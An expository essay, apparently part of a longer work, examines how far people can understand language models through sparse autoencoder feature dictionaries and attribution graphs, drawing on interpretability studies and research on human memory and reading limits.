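The labels for the random networks correctly described when a feature was active, even though those networks had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries of trained networks are equally uninformative, and their measurements suggest that they are more informative. The scores separated trained from random networks somewhat better in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a model with one layer. But a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has captured what a large network learned unless a random copy of the network scores much lower.

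A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good labels either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on three image models and three sets of pictures. All 27 dictionaries reproduced the models' activity well, each accounting for at least 89% of its variation, but their average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labelling method may be partly responsible, because the language model worked from written captions and never saw the pictures.

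### What people can do with one feature

Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people the same sort of task that the second language model gets. The participants studied two features of an image model, tried to work out what each one responded to, and then rated how active it would be on new pictures. Most of them correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water".

The participants found the second task much harder. The correlation between their ratings and the feature's real activity averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied a lot from person to person. A language model that saw only captions reached 0.66 and 0.88. So even people who had worked out the right label themselves could only partly predict the feature's activity. More detail seems to have helped. The feature was not active at all on six of the pictures, and the seven participants who recognised this for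 all or nearly all of them had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared people's scores with the language model's scores for each picture and found a correlation of 0.62. They see this as support for using a language model in place of people, but the support is weak because it comes from 14 pictures and two easy concepts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

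Boggust and colleagues tested whether people can use labels written by someone else. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features of GPT-2, some in ordinary English and some in a structured notation that resembles the search patterns programmers use. The notation can specify exact text, any form of a word, or any member of a category. For example, the label for a feature for afternoon and evening times is a member of the category "time" followed by the exact text "p.m."

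For each label, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activity on the three phrases minus its activity on the near miss. The test is demanding because participants can do well only if they know which similar phrases don't activate the feature. It comes close to what Strevens means by grasping a property, since participants must tell instances from non-instances without examples to copy.

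On 9 of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the structured label as with the English one. The English labels often included plausible but misleading extra details. One feature responds to the phrase "expected to", and its label added that the phrase indicates anticipation of future events. A participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means, but the feature was strongly active on it. Another participant read a label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" as covering any time in the evening and left out the "p.m."

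Short labels misled people as well. Many participants who saw only the category "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday". This barely activated the feature, which responds to days mentioned in full sentences. The longer English label had prompted them to write longer phrases.

Boggust and colleagues chose features that had accurate labels of both kinds, so their study shows that the wording of an accurate label affects what people learn from it. People would presumably do worse with a typical label from a dictionary of millions of features, because that label might be vague or wrong.

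### One word, many features

A feature can have an accurate label and still be too specific for the question a reader wants to answer. In the table above, the smallest dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, while the largest has eleven, each for something narrower. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". The dictionary has no single feature for saying "during", which would be active on all twelve. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the larger the dictionary, the less general its features seemed to be. This is a problem because a larger dictionary is also the obvious way to reduce the reconstruction error and fill the gaps.

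On some of the twelve prompts, any one of these features would play no part in the model saying "during", even though its label is "say 'during'". On some, the model would also still say the word if a researcher suppressed the feature. To learn how the model comes to say "during" in general, a reader would need to find all the features involved, and would have no way of knowing when they had found them all.

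A related problem, *feature absorption*, is harder to spot. A specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one, so the general feature doesn't activate on them. Ameisen and colleagues mention the possibility of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A reader who looked at examples of Chicago, Houston and Boston would accept the label "US cities" and be wrong about the two largest.

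Splitting may not be a fault. The model might have several different reasons for saying "during", each corresponding to one narrow feature, and Ameisen and colleagues allow for this. General and specific features can both be accurate, but an ordinary dictionary has only one level of detail for each concept, and that level depends partly on how many features the researchers trained. Researchers have proposed autoencoders that keep general and specific features side by side, which Ameisen and colleagues think may help.

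The splitting of San Francisco also shows that one network can have several dictionaries with different entries. The entries can differ for reasons other than dictionary size. Hu and colleagues stress that features are not a unique way of dividing up a network's activity, and they cite research in which separately trained autoencoders found different individual features but the same *subspace*, meaning the whole set of points that a group of features can reach when combined. In the two-neuron example, two other arrows could replace the directions for citations and Korean text and together reach the same points. If this holds widely, a group of features is more likely than any one of its members to be something that is really in the network.

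How much this matters depends on what understanding requires. Two people might each master a different dictionary of the same network, answer what-if questions about the network equally well, and still disagree about what its parts are. Both could understand the network on Ylikoski's account. Strevens would also ask whether the explanation they had grasped was correct, which is less clear if the features partly result from how someone trained the autoencoder. Williams and colleagues would probably say that both dictionaries can be correct, just as descriptions of a body's cells and of its organs can both be correct.

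### Using a dictionary as an index

A dictionary of features is much like the index of a book. A reader can look up a concept, find its feature and see the passages in which it is active. But the dictionary doesn't show how the features affect each other. It may have one entry for Texas and another for saying "Austin", but it doesn't record that the first contributes to the second.

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that an index is enough for someone who already knows what they are looking for. A bank that wants to know whether its loan model responds to an applicant's nationality needs only a handful of entries.

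Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that works this way. Their example is a language model that sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology, with a dictionary of 6,144 features. That is far smaller than Claude's dictionaries, but Kerrigan and colleagues still considered it impractical to look at every feature. Their tool ranks the features by their connection to a particular outcome. If a user wants to know why the model puts technology stories under business, the tool calculates how often the model makes that mistake among the articles on which each feature is active, and lists the features with the highest rates first.

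Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model with the tool. They generally found the rankings helpful, but Kerrigan and colleagues were evaluating the tool and did not test whether the students had learned anything true about the model. The tool showed only a few words around each active token, which was sometimes too little for the students to tell what a feature responded to, or whether the model had made a mistake or the article's official category was wrong. Copying such a snippet into the tool did not always reproduce the feature's activity, because words outside the snippet had influenced it. Some features made no sense to the students.

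The reply is right about many narrow questions, but it is weaker when the reader doesn't find an entry. Someone who looked up one of the London boroughs missing from the dictionary would be wrong to conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet lacks knowledge of it. Likewise, failing to find a feature for dangerous knowledge is poor evidence that a model lacks it.

Finding an entry may not settle the question either. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and to seeking power, but warned against reading much into this, because a model can represent lies without telling any. A model needs some such feature to follow the plot of a detective story. To find out whether a model is deceiving a user, a researcher has to know what the feature does on that occasion, which depends on the other active features. Similarly, most of the students asked to see all the news model's features that were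 active on one piece of text together, and one wanted to find groups of features that were active together and coincided with the model's mistakes.

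## Graphs with thousands of edges

An attribution graph records how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer, which an index of features leaves out. Papers usually present the graph as a small diagram of labelled boxes and arrows, which researchers produce by discarding parts of the full graph in several stages. Someone who fully understands the diagram may therefore understand much less than the full graph describes.

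### The full graph

According to Ameisen and colleagues, a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never back to an earlier token, but by a rough calculation more than a million edges are still possible.

Even the full graph is incomplete, because it treats the attention patterns as given. This matters little on some prompts and a great deal on others. For example, a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the graph for this prompt, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention layers take information from.

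On other prompts, attention is the part that most needs explaining. If a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model picked out that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

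The graph also contains only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter just as much. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents a fact about a person it has no information about, a researcher must find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

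Cross-layer transcoders make a graph easier to follow, but they can change its structure. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The shorter graph can't show this, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

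### Pruning and completeness

To decide what to remove, the researchers calculate how much each node influences the output. They first express the edges into each node as shares that add up to one, ignoring whether an edge raises or lowers activity. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and that one supplies a fifth of the output's, the path has a strength of 0.1. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the shares in a matrix $A$, one formula gives the influence of every node on every other:

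$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They call these thresholds arbitrary, but other papers use them, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *DifFRACT* (2026). The graphs in *DifFRACT*, which describe an image generator, start with about 10,000 nodes. Merging nodes that differ only in position reduces them to between 900 and 1,000 nodes, but leaves 270,000 to 410,000 edges to prune.

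The *completeness score* measures how much of the computation a graph accounts for. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which tests a newer kind of transcoder, defines it as a weighted average over the graph's nodes. The value for each node is the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, and nodes that influence the output more get more weight. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors too.

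Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The early cuts lower completeness only slightly. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers it by 0.04, while removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12.

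The 55-node graph accounts for about 70% of a node's input on average, a score of 0.70. The other 30% came from nodes that the researchers pruned or from activity that the dictionary failed to reproduce, called reconstruction error. A reader can recover the pruned nodes from the full graph but can't recover what the dictionary missed, and the score doesn't show how much of the missing input came from each. The score also doesn't measure how often these 55 nodes would give the right answer if they ran on their own. The missing input might be hundreds of negligible contributions, or it might include an error node on which the answer depends.

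Tracing an answer back to the prompt is harder than accounting for one node. If two features and an output form a chain, and each gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9. But only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the influence on the output can come from the words of the prompt through features. This share is the *replacement score*, and it falls as paths get longer. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

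### From the pruned graph to the diagram

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group the features into supernodes by hand and draw only the most interesting groups.

The diagram for "DAG" has three main paths. Features for "Digital" promote features for saying a D in the first position, "Analytics" does the same for an A in the second, and "Group" for a G in the third. These lead to features for saying "DA" and then "DAG". When the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, the features for saying "DA" became less active, as expected from the diagram.

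Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They describe the process as somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. A box's name can mislead readers about its contents. In a graph of the model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. It belongs in the group because of what it does on this prompt, but somebody who took the name as a description of the feature would make bad predictions about other prompts. Boxes that look alike can also contain very different numbers of features. The group for saying a D has six features and the group for saying an A has one. Suppressing that one feature at the standard strength barely affected the answer.

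Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the answer their diagrams account for. The diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. The completeness scores in the table therefore apply to the pruned graphs, and the diagrams most readers see have no score.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues could check one diagram more thoroughly than the others because it concerns adding two numbers below 100, so they could test its features on every such sum.

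Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, using several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path estimates the size more precisely. A third works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the estimate and the last digit together give 95.

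To test this, the researchers set the features in one group to the negative of their normal values and observed how the rest of the model changed. Anyone who had understood the diagram could have predicted the results. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate and did not affect the last digit.

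The exact answers are harder to predict. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. This would make sense if the model, with the 6 gone, added the 9 to itself, got 18, and kept the 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt".

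The 91 doesn't refute the diagram, which shows that the last digit should change but not what it should change to. The researchers had pushed the "ends in 6" features below zero rather than replacing a 6 with a 9. That state never occurs in normal use, and the diagram doesn't show what the model should do then. But if the first result had been the only one, the story would have looked like a confirmed detail of the mechanism.

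*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports a cleaner test. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model changed the year to 1998. The diagram of simple addition helped to predict the last digit of a date in a bibliography, which is good evidence that it describes something real.

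An attribution graph may not be the only good description of how models add. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show what looks like a lookup table. Transcoders learn to preserve information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. Someone who learned addition from the graph might predict the model's answers well without knowing about the helix.

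### How much the interventions prove

Tests like these are the main reason to believe the diagrams, but some of them are easier to pass than they look. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, which excites C. Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. The real test is whether C and the final answer then change as expected. The researchers also tend to suppress whole groups of features, often far more than is needed to switch them off, and to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

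Ameisen and colleagues also made broader checks on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. When they made the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original, the two had changed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs seem to be a decent guide to effects a few layers on, but a poor one to effects much later.

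### How often the method works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal, since nobody defined "satisfying" in advance. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

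Both figures date from March 2025, and nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the success rate or the hours. Since then, several groups have released free tools, so computing a graph no longer requires a laboratory's infrastructure. By the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published their replication, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. In much of this work, a person still has to read the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features, typically turning between 600 and 5,000 of them into 30 to 50 named supernodes.

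Newer transcoders have improved the scores slightly. At the same number of active features, the method in *Cross-Layer TopK* raises the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over the version that sets a fixed number of features for each layer. A higher score helps a reader only if the graph has not grown. Another method in the same comparison had the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction error, because it used 452 features per token where the others used 360, which created more paths for influence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the extreme case, a graph that includes every neuron. Its replacement score is a perfect 1.0, but it would be as hard to read as the network itself.

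*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs of longer texts, namely conversations of up to six turns. Its features each describe a whole turn instead of one token.

### Whether a circuit carries over to other prompts

A person learns more from one graph if the same parts do the same work on similar prompts. They also learn more about a task if the graph's parts are not just the ones every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties *consistency* and *specificity*. They measured both in five small open models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

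For each of 1,000 examples of a task, an automatic method selected the 10% of the model's parts that mattered most to the answer. The task's *circuit* consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani did this once with large parts (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and once with single neurons:

| Parts | Typical share of one example's parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
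|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. Removing the circuit for logic questions damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. Circuits made of neurons are specific, but the neurons in them mostly change from one example to the next. A second selection method gave the same contrast.

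Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. They call this evidence preliminary, and they did not use cross-layer transcoders. If the result holds more widely, a reader who has studied the features behind one answer will see few of them again in the next answer, even on the same task.

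Supernodes might recur across graphs even when the individual features in them do not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew much the same diagram each time, with shared groups for smallness and for opposites. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The overall pattern was therefore more stable than the list of features. Li and Subramani compared individual parts, so their results don't show whether groups are consistent. People also draw the groups by hand, so any consistency could partly come from how they choose to group features.

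The circuit also depends on the selection method. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the resulting circuits of large parts had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A claim about "the circuit for addition" therefore needs to include how the circuit was found.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use no replacement model, because such models often reproduce activations poorly and may not use the original's mechanisms. They look for a circuit, a small set of connections in the original model that is enough to answer one question. They test it by running the model with only those connections intact and giving the rest values from a corrupted version of the question. Their score is 1 if the circuit does exactly as well as the full model, and 0 if the difference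 is at least as large as the one that corrupting the question makes.

Wu and Barez found that 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the models they used, that is about 5,000 connections. These run between attention heads and whole MLP layers, which have no labels. Wu and Barez measured how much their circuits leave out, but a person can't read those circuits the way they can read the diagrams from Ameisen and colleagues.

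Such measurements need care. An older score that is meant to run from 0 to 1 gave one of the circuits 2.15, and the new score gave the same circuit 0. Wu and Barez also found that ranking connections by individual importance can miss small circuits. On astronomy questions, a standard ranking needed about 100,000 connections to do better than a random selection, although much smaller circuits existed. Pruning by influence might have a similar weakness and make some mechanisms look more spread out than they are.

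### An idealisation or a story

One could defend the diagrams as useful idealisations, like Kepler's laws, which ignore the planets' pull on one another. Ameisen and colleagues are open about what they omit, and they publish the interactive graphs so readers can examine them. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, which makes it harder to fit a story to the results.

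But astronomers can calculate how far the planets depart from Kepler's laws, so they know when they can safely ignore the difference. Nobody has made the equivalent calculation for most of these diagrams. The researchers also choose what to include partly by how interesting it is, and an uninteresting part can still decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues give an example, though not as a criticism. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, its features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the output, but features that represent the kind of expression help the model treat 9 as an intermediate step. These features are closely related to the "boring" maths features that the diagrams leave out, and a reader who knew only about the part that adds would predict 9.

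Interventions don't solve this problem, because researchers mostly suppress groups that are already in the diagram. A successful test shows that those groups matter but gives little evidence about what the diagram leaves out. For example, a test of the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" can succeed without revealing the direct paths from Dallas to "Austin".

The addition diagram is the easiest to defend as a legitimate idealisation. Researchers could check its features on every possible sum, it supports correct predictions about the tens and the last digit, and it also applied to a journal's date of publication. Its limits are also fairly clear, since nobody can use it to predict whether the model will answer 91 or 92. Most other diagrams concern tasks for which nobody can list all the inputs, and they have passed only a few coarse tests, so it is safer to treat them as well-supported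 stories about part of a mechanism. Measuring what they omit seems feasible, since *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* already defines a completeness score for graphs of named groups, counting only the grouped features as explained. Researchers could report the same score next to each diagram they draw by hand.

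## How much a person can take in

A more complete diagram of the mechanism would give its reader more to take in. People often object that human attention is too limited for this. They can mean that a person can hold only a few things in mind at once, that a person can read only so much in a working life, or that a person can check things carefully for only so long before starting to miss mistakes. Hiring more readers gets more reading done, but it doesn't let any one of them hold more in mind.

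### Holding things in mind

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes experiments in which people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable English words. A binary digit carries one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely options, and a random English word carries about ten, so five words carry about 50 bits and nine binary digits only nine. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of *chunks*, units that a person has learned to treat as one thing, rather than a fixed number of bits. The number is about seven for many kinds of material, though he suspected that the many sevens in psychology were a coincidence.

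Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, revisited Miller's number with four more decades of evidence. Cowan estimates that people who can't rehearse a list or combine its items can hold three to five chunks, with an average of about four. In one of Cowan's examples, someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters. Four is still a disputed estimate, and Cowan lists seven competing views, including that the limit is one of time and that it differs from task to task. Even Miller's seven is far below the 55 nodes of the pruned acronym graph.

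A graph stays on a researcher's screen, so she doesn't have to memorise it. Cowan leaves out experiments in which the items remain visible during recall, since people can then empty their memory and refill it. In the same way, a researcher can work through a graph of any size, a few nodes at a time, but she can't consider more than a few at once. She may not even manage four, because the intermediate results of her reasoning also take up space. Cowan mentions tasks in which people must compare each new item with the one three earlier, and these are hard even though three items should fit easily.

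People can also learn to put more into each chunk. Miller reports that Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits, for example calling 101 "5", until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who studied these schemes for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected, apparently because they could not yet rename the groups without effort.

Supernodes work a little like Smith's names, but nobody can recover the features in a supernode from its label, while Smith could recover every digit from the names he used. Smith also practised on the same eight groups of three digits over and over, and the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits mostly changed from one example to the next. With practice, a researcher could still learn to see a recurring pattern, such as a two-step path with a shortcut beside it, as a single chunk.

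### Reading 30 million features

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how quickly people turn information into behaviour. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The rates for memory champions, players of the video game *StarCraft* and people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded all fall between about 5 and 18 bits a second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing because it doesn't change the text.

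Zheng and Meister argue that the impression of taking in a whole scene at a glance, which would amount to far more than 10 bits, is an illusion. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and the rest feels sharp because it becomes sharp wherever people look. A researcher looking at an attribution graph that fills a screen could easily have the same illusion, and feel that she is seeing all of it when she is reading one or two labels.

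The estimate is also too low to apply directly to dictionaries, because people read faster than that. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English. The difference hardly matters when explaining why the senses gather about 100 million times more information than people act on, which is their aim, but it matters more when estimating how long a dictionary will take to read.

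Suppose that a label has ten words, or about 50 characters, and so carries about 50 bits. The table below shows how long one person would need for a dictionary of 30 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, if a working year has 2,000 hours:

| What the reader does | Time per feature | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the label at 28 to 45 bits a second | 1.1 to 1.8 seconds | 5 to 7 |
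| Reads the label at 10 bits a second | 5 seconds | 21 |
| Reads the label and looks at some examples | 1 minute | 250 |
| Studies the feature properly | 1 hour | 15,000 |

The third row is the easiest to check. Thirty million minutes are 500,000 hours, and 500,000 divided by 2,000 is 250.

One person could read every label in the dictionary in less than half a career, but would learn little beyond a language model's description of what each feature responds to. A minute per feature is more reasonable but still short. At the reading speeds in the table, a person could read about 340 to 540 words in that time, which is enough for the label and perhaps twenty short passages, with no time to think about them. A researcher probably needs closer to an hour for an abstract feature in the middle layers if she also has to examine what it connects to.

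The result therefore depends mostly on what counts as reading a feature, but also on the number of features. At one minute per feature, reading the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take 100 person-years. Reading a dictionary with a billion live features, built to cover much rarer concepts, would take more than 8,000.

A large organisation with 250 readers could get through the 30 million features in a year, at 120,000 features each. The difficulty is combining what they learn. Suppose one reader has learned how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of 36 + 59, and another has learned how it works out the last digit. Neither can explain why the model answers 95 until one learns what the other knows. That is easy here, because each can state their part in a sentence. But if an answer depends on thirty parts that nobody can state more briefly, adding readers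 doesn't help, because whoever combines the parts can still hold only a few chunks in mind at once.

### Checking for hours

The calculation also assumes that a reader gives the last feature of the year as much attention as the first, which is unlikely. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour.

Checking labels could be a task of this kind. At one label a minute, a reader checks 480 in an eight-hour day. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the reader has to stay alert through long runs of correct ones to catch about five errors. The comparison isn't exact, since a reader can pause or slow down and a radar operator can't. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected are also weak evidence of what an ordinary employee could keep up all year, because most come from tasks that last seconds or minutes,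 often performed by champions.

More staff can ease this limit, unlike the limit on what one person can hold in mind. People can work in short shifts, or two people can check each label separately, though the second check raises the total from 250 person-years to 500. It helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. If a label is wrong in a way that the examples don't reveal, as with the feature that Ameisen and colleagues first took to be for sums ending in 5, both people will probably approve it.

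### What happens when explanations get longer

The memory experiments used lists of words and digits, but Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested explanations directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Each explanation was a short set of if–then rules, supposedly learned by a computer, about which foods or medicines suit particular aliens, a subject chosen so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer to that check. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others were excluded because they had failed the practice questions.

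New concepts slowed people down more than extra length did. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Each new concept the rules introduced added about six seconds in both settings. Repeating the same conditions in more of the rules had no significant effect.

People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a definition on a separate line may make the rules harder to scan, or that readers may be quicker with one long line than with two short ones. This matters for attribution graphs because every supernode is a newly named concept. The name makes the diagram shorter, but a reader who needs to know what it stands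 for has to look elsewhere.

None of these variations significantly changed how often people were right. People did make more errors on questions about changed circumstances than on simple predictions, whatever the explanation looked like. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), had much the same result. In pilot studies, though, asking people to hurry made them much less accurate. A reader with exactly one minute per feature would therefore probably make more mistakes on the difficult ones.

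In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models that researchers usually regard as interpretable. They asked what each model would predict and how its prediction would change if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes as the number of operations needed to run the model increased.

All these explanations were tiny, with at most ten lines of rules and five new concepts. If each concept always added six seconds, a diagram with 40 supernodes would add only four minutes to a question, which any researcher could spare. But the time per concept could well rise once there are more concepts than a person can keep in mind, and experiments that stop at five can't show whether it does.

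### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

People can also follow an explanation and still fail to notice that the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. For ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

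In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-input formula did best, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. People who saw the two-input formula did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

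The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The formula might have distracted people from the strange apartment, or people who had just worked out the model's inflated price might have kept their own estimates too close to that number. In the third experiment, participants guessed the price themselves before they knew there was a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. That fits both explanations. In the fourth, the researchers no longer asked anyone to work out the model's price, but people who saw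 the formula still did worse unless a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that distraction was at least a large part of the problem.

Seeing inside a model can still help people who are looking for a flaw and have time to think. The participants were members of the public who had only just met the formula. The researchers used the same formula to find the model's weakness. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they invented an apartment to exploit that. For someone reading an attribution graph, the experiments suggest a simple precaution, which is to look closely at the prompt and write down what a sensible answer would be before opening the graph.

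### Taking a few features at a time

The best response to these numbers is that nobody needs to take in a whole network at once. Programmers work on software much too long for anyone to hold in mind. A programmer who uses a sorting function needs to know what goes in and what comes out, and can ignore the hundred lines in between. If people can understand features independently in the same way, they can study a few at a time and build up an understanding of a large network. Ameisen and colleagues designed the interface for their graphs with something like this in mind. A reader follows one path at a time and can return to earlier nodes.

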